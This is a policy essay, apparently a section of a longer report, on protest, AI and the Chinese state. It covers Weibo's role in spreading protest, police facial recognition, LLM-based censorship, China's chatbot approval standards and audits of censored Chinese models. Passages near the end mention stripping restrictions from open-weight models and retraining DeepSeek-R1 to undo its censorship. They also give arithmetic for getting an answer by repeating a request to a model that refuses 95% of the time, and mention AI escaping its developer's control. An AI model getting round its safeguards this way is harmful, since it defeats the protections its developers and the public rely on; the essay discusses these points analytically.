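The best evidence that information spreads protests in China comes from Weibo, a service similar to Twitter that started in August 2009. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, drew on 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013, of which about 4 million mentioned protests or strikes. Because there are no official figures on protests and strikes, they used reports gathered outside mainland China, which covered thousands of these events between 2006 and 2017.

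Cities with close ties on Weibo also resemble each other in other ways, so their protests may have a shared cause. Two factory towns, for example, may both have strikes because the same industry is in trouble. The researchers measured how closely cities were connected by counting how often users in one reposted messages from the other on unrelated subjects. They then tested whether a protest in one city made protests in closely connected cities more likely over the next two days. Finally, they removed the part of this pattern that existed before Weibo, since those connections could not have caused it.

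Weibo raised the chance of a protest spreading to another city by an estimated 34% of the average probability of a protest. For strikes, the estimate was 21% of the average probability of a strike. Most of the spread was between events with the same cause, but some was between events with different causes, for example from a protest against corruption to one about pollution.

Weibo had a greater effect on large waves of protest. Qin and colleagues measured a wave by the cities that had protests in the same week. Just before Weibo began, the largest wave reached cities with about 4% of China's population. They estimate that by 2013 the largest wave would have reached cities with 6% of the population without Weibo and nearly 15% with it.

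Almost none of the posts told people where or when to meet, because censors removed those details. People mostly wrote about the cause of a protest and how angry it made them, and protests spread anyway. The researchers suggest that news of a protest in another city may show people that the government is tolerating protests for the moment, or that several protests at once are more likely to win concessions. This helps explain why officials in the censorship studies deleted posts about a protest whether or not the author supported it.

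But officials also want to read about grievances, and Qin and colleagues argue that a government can't learn from posts without letting other citizens read them too. AI may weaken that argument. A language model could read every post before publication, summarise the complaints for officials and block the posts that contain them. The researchers' estimates are good evidence that networks carry protest from city to city. They are weaker evidence that Chinese networks would still do so in 2026, because they come from a period when censorship was looser and mostly happened after publication.

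### What happens when people expect a large crowd

An experiment in Hong Kong found that news of a bigger crowd made students less likely to join a protest, whereas in the threshold model such news always raises turnout. For *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked university students whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest against the government and how many others they expected. The day before the protest, the researchers told a randomly chosen group the truth about other people's plans.

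Students who learned that more people planned to join the march than they had thought became less likely to join it themselves, while those who learned that fewer planned to join became more likely. Cantoni and colleagues call this "strategic substitutes", meaning that each person treats the others' effort as a replacement for his own, so a student who expects a huge march may decide he isn't needed.

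The finding may not hold on the mainland. Hong Kong allowed large marches at the time, and a student who stayed at home could be fairly sure that others would go. In Chengdu the first few people in the street risked arrest, so a bigger crowd made each person safer as well as making the protest stronger. The Weibo estimates also suggest a difference from Hong Kong, since protests in one city made protests elsewhere more likely.

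Still, the experiment suggests that AI which exaggerates a crowd would not necessarily help organisers. The same fake video could bring out frightened people who want safety in numbers and keep at home those who think they are no longer needed.

### Persuading people and doing the organiser's work

AI can also argue with people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with British volunteers. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again.

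The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

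Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser.

Attending a protest in China is very different from giving away a few pence. The volunteers had agreed to talk to a stranger and risked nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply where more is at stake or where the listener already trusts the persuader. They also cite earlier work in which effects on opinion did not predict effects on action.

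The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, about ten months after the conversation for most of them, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The fading matters less to someone who needs people in the street that night than to someone trying to change public opinion over several years.

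Both organisers and the government could use AI's persuasive advantage in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that cheap access could help grassroots activists, but that influence could also shift to whoever owns the systems and decides which positions they argue for. In China, that shift would probably favour the government, because companies that offer chatbots to the public operate under its rules.

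An AI agent could also do much of organisers' work besides persuasion, such as collecting videos, checking where they were filmed, translating them and answering hundreds of messages. A few people abroad could then run what once took a larger group. Qi's projection was a simple example of acting from a distance, since he controlled it with a remote switch.

Inside China, the main obstacle for organisers is discovery by the police. Regulators expect online services to verify users' identities and keep logs, so an organiser who used a Chinese AI agent could leave evidence against everyone the agent contacted. He could avoid that record by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on his own computer, but he would still have to reach other people through apps that the police may check. AI reduces the effort of preparing a protest more than it reduces the risk of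 attending one, and the risk probably matters more to most people.

### Job losses as a reason to protest

AI could also cause protests. If companies replaced workers with software, some might demonstrate over dismissals or unpaid wages, as Chinese workers already do in other disputes. Workers led about a quarter of the protests in the Monitor's latest count. The headline figures classify protests by who led them and don't include whether automation played a part, so they don't show how much unrest AI has caused so far.

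The Weibo study found that strikes spread mainly within a single industry, which suggests why this grievance might spread. A factory closure usually angers one town, but software that replaces translators or call-centre staff could put people in the same occupation out of work in many cities at about the same time. They would share a complaint without having to hear about it from one another.

Protests over jobs lost to AI would threaten the party even if AI gave the police every advantage in surveillance, because surveillance would not restore those jobs. But the obvious remedies are domestic, such as unemployment pay or limits on dismissals. Beijing would need foreign help only if it wanted to slow the adoption of AI and feared losing business to countries that did not.

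### Fake accounts and false crowds

Language models can write an organiser's messages, but they can also be used to bury those messages under distracting posts. They could write posts like those from Zhanggong in far larger numbers and word each one differently. Users looking for news of a protest would then have to find it among thousands of posts about the economy, or among invented reports of protests elsewhere.

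False announcements could do more damage than distraction. If the police, or a prankster, announce a gathering that nobody has planned, the people with the lowest thresholds arrive first, find themselves alone and may be arrested. They are then less likely to believe the next announcement, even if it is real, and without them the people with slightly higher thresholds stay at home too. In the model, losing the trust of one or two of the people with the lowest thresholds is enough to stop a crowd of 100 from forming.

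Readers probably can't protect themselves by judging what sounds true. In the British experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt lied to. Labelling messages as AI-written may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labels did not make messages less persuasive.

A forged announcement threatens officials as well, but the government can deny it through every newspaper and television channel in the country and delete it from Chinese platforms. An organiser who discovers a false announcement in his name can deny it only on the channel where people have just stopped trusting him.

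People can keep impostors out by listening only to those they know, as some protesters did in 2022 when they traded information within small networks of friends. But they would then lose much of what made those protests unusual, which was that people acted on videos from strangers in cities they had never visited.

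## Facial recognition and local unrest: AI as a tool of the police

Claim 2 is that AI would help dissent more than it helps the police. Police use of AI is better documented than dissidents' use, because Chinese government agencies publish many of their contracts. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used these contracts to study whether local police buy facial recognition after unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them.

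### Records of unrest and of police purchases

To measure unrest, the researchers used GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. They took 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 and sorted them into protests, demands (such as calls for aid or a change of leadership) and threats (such as to boycott). Only about a quarter were protests, so "unrest" in this study often means something milder than a protest.

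To measure purchases, the researchers matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. They found 28,023 contracts between these companies and the police or other security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

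The researchers then counted events and contracts in each prefecture, the level of government below the province, for every three-month period.

### Whether police buy facial recognition after unrest

Police bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. In the study, roughly 18 more unrest events in a prefecture (one standard deviation) were followed by about 0.7 more contracts the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

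But something else could cause both the unrest and the police's software purchases. A factory boom, for example, might bring labour disputes and also more tax revenue for the police to spend. So Beraja and colleagues looked for unrest that happened partly because of the weather. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, but it has no other obvious effect on whether the police buy software. If purchases rise after quarters when the weather favoured unrest, the unrest is probably the cause.

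They did this in four steps:

1. They collected 18 daily weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, from the station nearest each prefecture.
2. They combined these with a record of whether unrest had occurred anywhere else in China that day, since good weather does not bring people out when nobody has a reason to protest.
3. They used LASSO, a statistical method that discards weak predictors, to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. This left them less freedom to pick the weather that gave the answer they wanted.
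4. They added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and compared it with police purchases in the next.

This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data, and the median across 100 different divisions was 0.24. The researchers also accounted for local income and government revenue, because weather could also affect police budgets by damaging the local economy, and the results barely changed.

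The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. This suggests they weren't buying the technology only to look busy after a protest, since they would then have had little reason to change their hiring.

### Whether facial recognition reduces later unrest

Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how prefectures with different amounts of it responded to similar weather. In simplified form, they estimated:

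unrest = *a* × favourable weather + *b* × police AI + *c* × (favourable weather × police AI)

"Police AI" is all the AI that local security agencies had bought up to the previous quarter. The equation also allows for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes. If *c* is negative, favourable weather produces less unrest where the police have more AI.

They estimated *a* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23. One unit of favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 units in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, and by 0.69 units, a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation larger. Facial recognition combined with new cameras cut the effect of weather by more than half, while cameras alone had no clear effect. This makes sense if the police previously had more footage than they could search.

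This second result is less certain than the first. The basic estimate of *c* narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although it passes with a control for population. Unlike the weather, the stock of police AI is not effectively random, since a police chief who buys facial recognition may also recruit informants or detain organisers earlier.

The researchers tested several such explanations. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no similar effect, so the result does not simply reflect modern local government. Past unrest did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the estimate. The researchers did not measure informants or early detentions.

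Censorship is another problem, because GDELT counts only events that reach the news. If prefectures with more police AI also suppress more reports, unrest there will appear to fall even if people protest as often as before. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which they expected censors to treat differently. That makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

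The protests of November 2022 are a reason not to conclude that China is stable mainly because of AI. Police had used facial recognition for years by then, and people still protested in many cities. The technology helped police more afterwards. According to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), they traced even protesters who had covered their faces, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. A system that makes local unrest less frequent may still fail to stop a national wave of protests.

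### What police contracts did for the companies

The contracts also helped the companies develop new products. A police contract brings in money and can give a company access to large amounts of government data to train its software on.

Beraja and colleagues followed companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, but this split is approximate because the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time.

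Before companies won police contracts, their output had not been growing faster than other companies' output, which suggests that the contracts did not simply go to better companies. They also did better than companies whose first contract came from a non-security body in the same kind of prefecture, and were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that other facial recognition companies lost out, but they could not tell whether the contracts drew talent and money away from other fields of AI.

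Research on facial recognition in China describes a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, and the purchases improve the technology, which strengthens the government. The argument for cooperation depends on fear of unrest making officials cautious about AI, but in the period studied, that fear led them to buy more of it.

### Police, courts and censors since 2023

Unlike facial recognition, which matches faces, a large language model can summarise reports and suggest what to do next. A report by Ryan and colleagues, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes how these models have spread through Chinese policing, courts and censorship. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the research, which relies largely on procurement documents, state media and job advertisements.

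Police already collect more data than they can easily use. A camera may recognise a man in the street, but officers have to connect that with other records and reach him in time. To do this, many cities are building "city brains" that combine cameras and other sensors in one system. In 2023, for example, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered software that would detect crowds gathering and raise an alarm. Hangzhou added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its city brain in February 2025. The same month, police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles.

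These are mostly the agencies' own announcements, which show what the police have installed but not whether it works. Ryan and colleagues think generative AI in city brains is at a fairly early stage.

Prosecutors in Shanghai have gone further. In 2023 they began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and in March 2025 they added DeepSeek. The system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who disagrees with its recommendation to prosecute has to explain why and complete an approval form. An older Shanghai system helps decide whom to arrest or release before trial, based on more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job and credit history. Two academics who were allowed to study it found that defendants learned its recommendation but not what data it relied on or how accurate it was.

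Political cases are a small part of this work. A similar system in Anhui province handles theft, injuries and traffic offences, and reportedly cuts prosecutors' review time by 50–70%. Faster prosecution could help the authorities after a protest, but Chinese courts already convict 99.7% of defendants, so AI can hardly make a conviction more likely.

Censorship has changed more since 2013, when people still made most of the judgements about protest topics. Ryan and colleagues report that AI now does much of the censoring and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies, sell their censorship systems to smaller firms. Tencent's system also assigns users risk scores and can check workplace group chats.

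Human reviewers still handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, employers asked for "political acumen" and most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan (about $420 to $840) a month. Many also wanted reviewers to report the software's mistakes so engineers could correct them. Ryan and colleagues expect future systems to need fewer reviewers.

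American AI companies sometimes find related projects among their own users. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool ran on other companies' models. According to GBH (2025), the operators claimed it sent Chinese security services live reports about protests in the West.

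In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned more such accounts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to create social media*, one user had asked for help planning a tool to search X, Facebook and other sites for political, ethnic or religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another had drafted a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs. Neowin noted that the accounts had not used OpenAI's models for the monitoring itself, and that OpenAI could not confirm whether any government body had used the search tool. The cases show that people were designing surveillance products and hoped officials would buy them, but not that the products worked.

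### Whether repression makes the government's AI worse

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, argues that repression spoils the data that a censor's AI learns from. The AI learns to recognise forbidden posts from examples, but when people are afraid, they write fewer such posts or use puns and code words, so it has less to learn from. Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares this with facial recognition software that makes more mistakes about groups that rarely appear in its training images.

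Yang has tested part of this argument using AI and a dataset on Chinese censorship. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he found in an experiment that the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression before. He called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* he calls it an "authoritarian data problem" and applies it to authoritarian control in general.

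The broader claim goes beyond the experiment. Facial recognition uses pictures of faces, which cameras can capture even when people hide their opinions. Yang's result is therefore compatible with that of Beraja and colleagues. AI may be good at finding people who attended a protest but poor at predicting who will attend the next one.

Yang also argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data won't solve the problem. This is harder to accept for large language models. They learn from text by people all over the world, including people who criticise the party freely, so they may recognise a complaint that nobody in China has dared to post. They would still struggle with new code words. The reviewers in ASPI's job advertisements partly solve this by explaining such words to the software. On this evidence, repression makes automated censorship more expensive and less accurate,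 especially in a crisis, but doesn't make it useless.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can reinforce a government's mistakes. Suppose software wrongly marks a district as dangerous. The police send more officers there and make more arrests, and the arrests look like proof that the software was right. In a democracy, journalists, courts or opposition politicians may expose the error. An authoritarian government has silenced many of the people who would do this, so its leaders may go on trusting a false picture of the country.

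They made this case in a *Foreign Affairs* essay and did not test it. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), one of the three calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and points to Yang's work as real social science that supports something similar. But Yang measured how accurately software censors posts, not what leaders believe.

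A case from Xinjiang fits the first part of the argument. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of a police system there wrongly classified some people as "high risk", and that officers had orders to follow it without question. These errors harmed the people it misidentified, but the case does not show that they led leaders in Beijing to make a bad decision. A police force that worries more about missing an organiser than about detaining an innocent person may accept many false alarms.

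Even if Farrell, Newman and Wallace are right, their argument gives the party a reason for restraint only if its leaders realise that the software is misleading them. If they trust the software, they will probably buy more of it.

### Who gains more from AI

The evidence on state-run AI goes against claim 2. Beraja and colleagues made the only direct estimate of AI's effect on unrest in China, and they found that AI helped the police. No comparable study measures how much AI has helped Chinese protesters, and the research on Weibo is about social media rather than AI.

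The estimate covers only facial recognition before 2021, and language models might change the balance between police and organisers. They help organisers write and translate, but they also make the police's cameras, identity records and power to give orders to companies more useful, and access to the same model doesn't give organisers any of these.

If AI helps the police more than it helps dissidents, a party that fears dissent should want better AI sooner. Mike Gallagher made this objection to Elon Musk in 2023, and the purchasing records support it. The party can also restrict what chatbots tell the public while its police buy the most capable systems available, so strict rules for services offered to the public are not evidence that it wants to slow AI down.

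A bargain with the West would be difficult for the same reason. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues that "AI safety" should include protection from government abuse, and gives the party's surveillance as its main example. A Western government that accepted this definition would be asking Beijing to give up the uses of AI that best protect its rule.

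### Open-weight models that citizens run themselves

The balance could be different for open-weight models, which people can run without leaving a record with a company. Someone who has downloaded one can use it offline and remove some of its restrictions, and nobody can recall the copy. They could use it to summarise banned books, translate foreign reports or write a hundred versions of the same leaflet.

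There is little evidence that people in China use open-weight models for dissent on any scale. They would need a fairly powerful computer and enough interest to set the model up. That interest may be rare, since the students who received free VPNs in Beijing mostly ignored them. A downloaded model also has no information about a protest that began that morning unless the user supplies it.

The police benefit from open-weight models too. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models, so a county police bureau can run one on its own computers and connect it to its cameras and files. Protesters can use the same models, but only the police have a surveillance network to connect them to.

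Open-weight models are still where fear of dissent gives Beijing its best reason for restraint, because it controls them less than it controls a licensed chatbot. It can order Chinese companies to stop publishing their most capable models, which would also deprive some local police of a cheap tool, but it can't give that order to a foreign company. Blocking the download would stop many people, but anyone with a VPN or a memory stick could still bring the model in. Beijing would then depend on the foreign developer choosing not to publish the next version.

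## Chatbot rules since 2023: testing models for political content

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to show regulators that the chatbot rarely produces forbidden content. Because these rules set numerical standards for a model's behavior, they are a good test of claim 3, that the measures produced by fear for party rule also reduce dangers Western governments care about.

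### How regulators softened the 2023 draft

ChatGPT's release showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) required everything such software produced to be "true and accurate", in DigiChina's translation. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, the draft's demands for accuracy were effectively impossible to meet.

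Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for weaker wording. Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), came out in July and took effect on 15 August. It relaxed the draft in several places:

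- **Scope.** The draft could be read as covering research and development. The final version exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.
- **Accuracy.** Providers now have to take "effective measures" to make output more accurate. The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services* attributes the change to criticism of the draft.
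- **Corrections.** The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version still asks for retraining but sets no deadline, a concession that The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* thinks probably came from consulting the industry.
- **Assessment.** Under the draft, every public service needed a security assessment. The final version requires one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.
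- **Fines.** The draft included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) where no other law set a penalty. The final version drops them but lets regulators suspend a service.

The political restrictions hardly changed between the draft and the final rules. Both require chatbots to respect the "core socialist values" and ban incitement to subvert the state or split the country. The final version dropped a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but added a ban on harming the nation's image. It also required companies to report illegal content to the authorities. Regulators mainly relaxed requirements that would have slowed developers down, and kept the ones that protect the party.

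They gave way largely for economic reasons. China's economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and new American limits on chip exports seemed to threaten Chinese AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed the final rules directly after the CAC. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, summed up the mood in the title of an analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

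The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that the party goes through a cycle, loosening control when it feels technologically weak and tightening it when it feels strong. The pattern fits 2023, but the economic slump and the shock of ChatGPT came at the same time, so it's hard to tell which mattered more. If the paper is right, Beijing will be least willing to accept burdensome safety rules when it thinks it is losing the AI race.

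### Taking a chatbot through approval

Under the Interim Measures, a general chatbot open to the public needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC because it can influence public opinion. The measures don't apply to a model that a bank runs only for its own staff.

Two documents explain how to prepare for this. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) as a technical document. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

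Both documents list the same 31 risks. They class eight as violations of the core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern business conduct, personal rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

Before collecting training data, the company samples each source, such as a website, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters everything that remains. The people who label examples for the model must be trained and pass an assessment, and a reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety.

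Next, the company trains the model to avoid forbidden answers and tests it on at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers all 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable before any filter is applied. A model can therefore pass with one bad answer in ten, and the company can use filters to stop some of those from reaching users.

Two further tests check when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. The bank of questions it should answer has to include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot decline every question about politics. On some political subjects, the model has to give an answer that the examiners will accept.

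| Requirement | TC260 (2024) | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Data source to reject | Over 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Same |
| Training data checked by people | At least 4,000 items, 96% acceptable | Same, for each type of data |
| Training data checked by software | At least 10% of the data, 98% acceptable | Same, for each type of data |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Same |
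| Bank of questions on all 31 risks | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Same |
| Acceptable answers | 90% of at least 1,000, in three separate checks | 90% of at least 1,000, in two separate checks |
| Questions to refuse | At least 95% refused, from a sample of 300 | Same |
| Questions to answer | At most 5% refused, from a sample of 300 | Same |
| When to act against a user | Three forbidden inputs in a row, or five in a day | The company sets and announces its own limit |

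The numbers in the 2025 standard are almost identical to those in the 2024 document, but several have less formal weight. The 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass mark in its main text, and moves most of the others to an appendix "for reference". It also omits the 2024 rule that a company building on another firm's model must choose one already filed with the authorities. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

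Under the 2024 document, a company may assess its own chatbot or hire an outside agency. If it assesses the chatbot itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment must sign the report, which the company submits to the authorities with its filing. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with the CAC, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the think tank CEIAS.

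After launch, the company has to monitor what users type, employ people to watch the service, and test the model again after a major update. Under the Interim Measures, inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

### Enforcement in 2025

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was taking "extraordinary steps" to stop AI from threatening party rule, as quoted in Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025). The newspaper said chatbots must pass an "ideological test" before launch, and dated the formal rules to November, when the new standard took effect.

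Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* includes a longer extract, with the authorities' claim that they removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content during three months of a campaign. In Chinese regulation, "illegal or harmful" covers pornography and false information as well as political speech, so the figure shows that officials are active but not how much political material they removed.

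People familiar with the government's thinking also told the newspaper that officials worried overly strict rules could leave China second to the United States in AI. The regulators who revised the 2023 draft faced the same conflict between control and growth.

### What audits of Chinese models have found

The rules should produce models that avoid some political questions and give the official view on others. Audits have found both.

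Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. The questions concerned events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. According to CEIAS's summary of the results, the Chinese models refused 30–60% of the questions and the Western ones 0–3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate.

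The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so lower capability in the Chinese models can't be the only cause. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but where a model came from mattered more than the language. Pan and Xu warn that they did not show that regulation caused the differences they observed between models. They wrote the questions in June 2023, and several of the models they tested are now far out of date.

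A newer test suggests that the pattern has lasted. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting various claims. Except for Z.ai's GLM 5.2, the Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to write posts based on factual criticism of China than to write posts making comparable harmless claims.

This caution seems to be specific to China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics and 100 about sensitive American ones. R1's answers differed significantly from those of the comparison models on China but not on the United States. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the result measures how far R1's answers differ from Western ones, not how accurate they are.

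Refusals alone don't prove censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models from several countries about political figures, and all of them refused some questions. Some apparent refusals occurred because the model didn't know the person. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere, and a lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain that difference.

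Slanted answers are harder to count than refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, while MiniMax M2 scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English. The reasoning R1 wrote out before answering included a reminder to convey the "One China principle" accurately. The test is small, but it shows how a model can follow the official line without refusing to answer.

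*DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was asked whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties, it called the policy "scientifically based and timely" and said that the government always puts people's lives and health first. An answer like this would help a model on test questions it isn't allowed to refuse.

Chinese companies under the same regulator have also trained their models to behave quite differently. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts designed to study censorship in DeepSeek-R1 and ran them on QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model. QwQ clearly refused only 13, most of them about the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. This count covers only refusals, so QwQ may still have given slanted answers.

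### What happens when someone else runs the model

A company can censor a chatbot by training the model or by adding software around it that checks questions and answers and can block them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek's online service on 646 sensitive topics in early 2025. The service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

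Someone who downloads DeepSeek's open-weight model avoids the company's online filter, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training. *R1dacted* found that R1 still censored its answers when run locally. A foreign developer could reduce this by training the model further on the answers it avoids, or could add instructions to answer fully.

The effect may depend on who hosts the model. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, the version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not give the unusual answers on China that DeepSeek's own version gave. This seems to conflict with the finding about local copies, but the two studies used different questions and measures, and the audit does not explain what differed between the hosted versions. It is therefore unclear how much R1's political training still affects its answers when another company runs it.

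Inside China, a company can run an open-weight model internally without filing it, because the Interim Measures exempt services not offered to the public. The 2025 standard is meant to extend control to public services that run on a phone or laptop. Users must activate these services through official channels, and the provider must install a keyword library, keep logs and send updates whenever the device goes online. These duties apply to the provider, not to someone who downloads the model and runs it with other software.

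The party can probably tolerate that gap if few people use it, but a model that could help make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if only one person misused it.

### Which parts could serve other dangers

The rules do some good by Western standards, because they oblige companies to protect privacy and reduce discrimination. Foreign researchers told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography than American ones and are less likely to steer users toward self-harm, according to Slashdot. Claim 3 is true to that extent. But these harms are different from the dangers that would justify an international agreement, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

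The 2024 TC260 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help write malicious software or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for any of this. The 2025 standard leaves the passage out, and none of its 31 risks refers to such weapons or to an AI that copies itself. A request for help with a pathogen might count as "other content prohibited by laws", but a company could fill that category with questions about something else.

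Several parts of the system could still be put to wider use:

- **Testing before release.** Companies already maintain banks of questions, test new models and repeat the tests after major updates. They could add tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons.
- **The registry.** The CAC knows which public services exist and can ask how companies built them. It could demand the results of safety tests in the same filing.
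- **The power to withdraw a product.** Regulators can order a company to suspend a chatbot, whether the problem is political or biological.
- **Monitoring and emergency plans.** The 2025 standard asks companies to watch for attacks, prepare for emergencies and look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

Other parts would not transfer well. Keyword lists catch names and slogans, but a chemist can describe a reaction without using a forbidden word. The pass marks are high enough for a censor who wants to keep a subject out of everyday conversation, but far too low for a government trying to stop a determined poisoner. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

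The exemption for internal use is a more basic problem, because an AI system might escape its developer's control during testing, before there is a public service to register. The power to suspend a service also wouldn't help much with copies of an open-weight model.

### Whether content rules crowd out other safety work

Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that China is short of tools for catastrophic risks because its regulators and companies concentrated on whether models' political content matched party priorities. The United States, by contrast, has independent evaluators, a government centre that works on standards, and AI companies with large testing teams. Knight and Singer add that China's focus is widening, and that a government framework of September 2025 discusses weapons, as well as AI that copies itself beyond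 human control.

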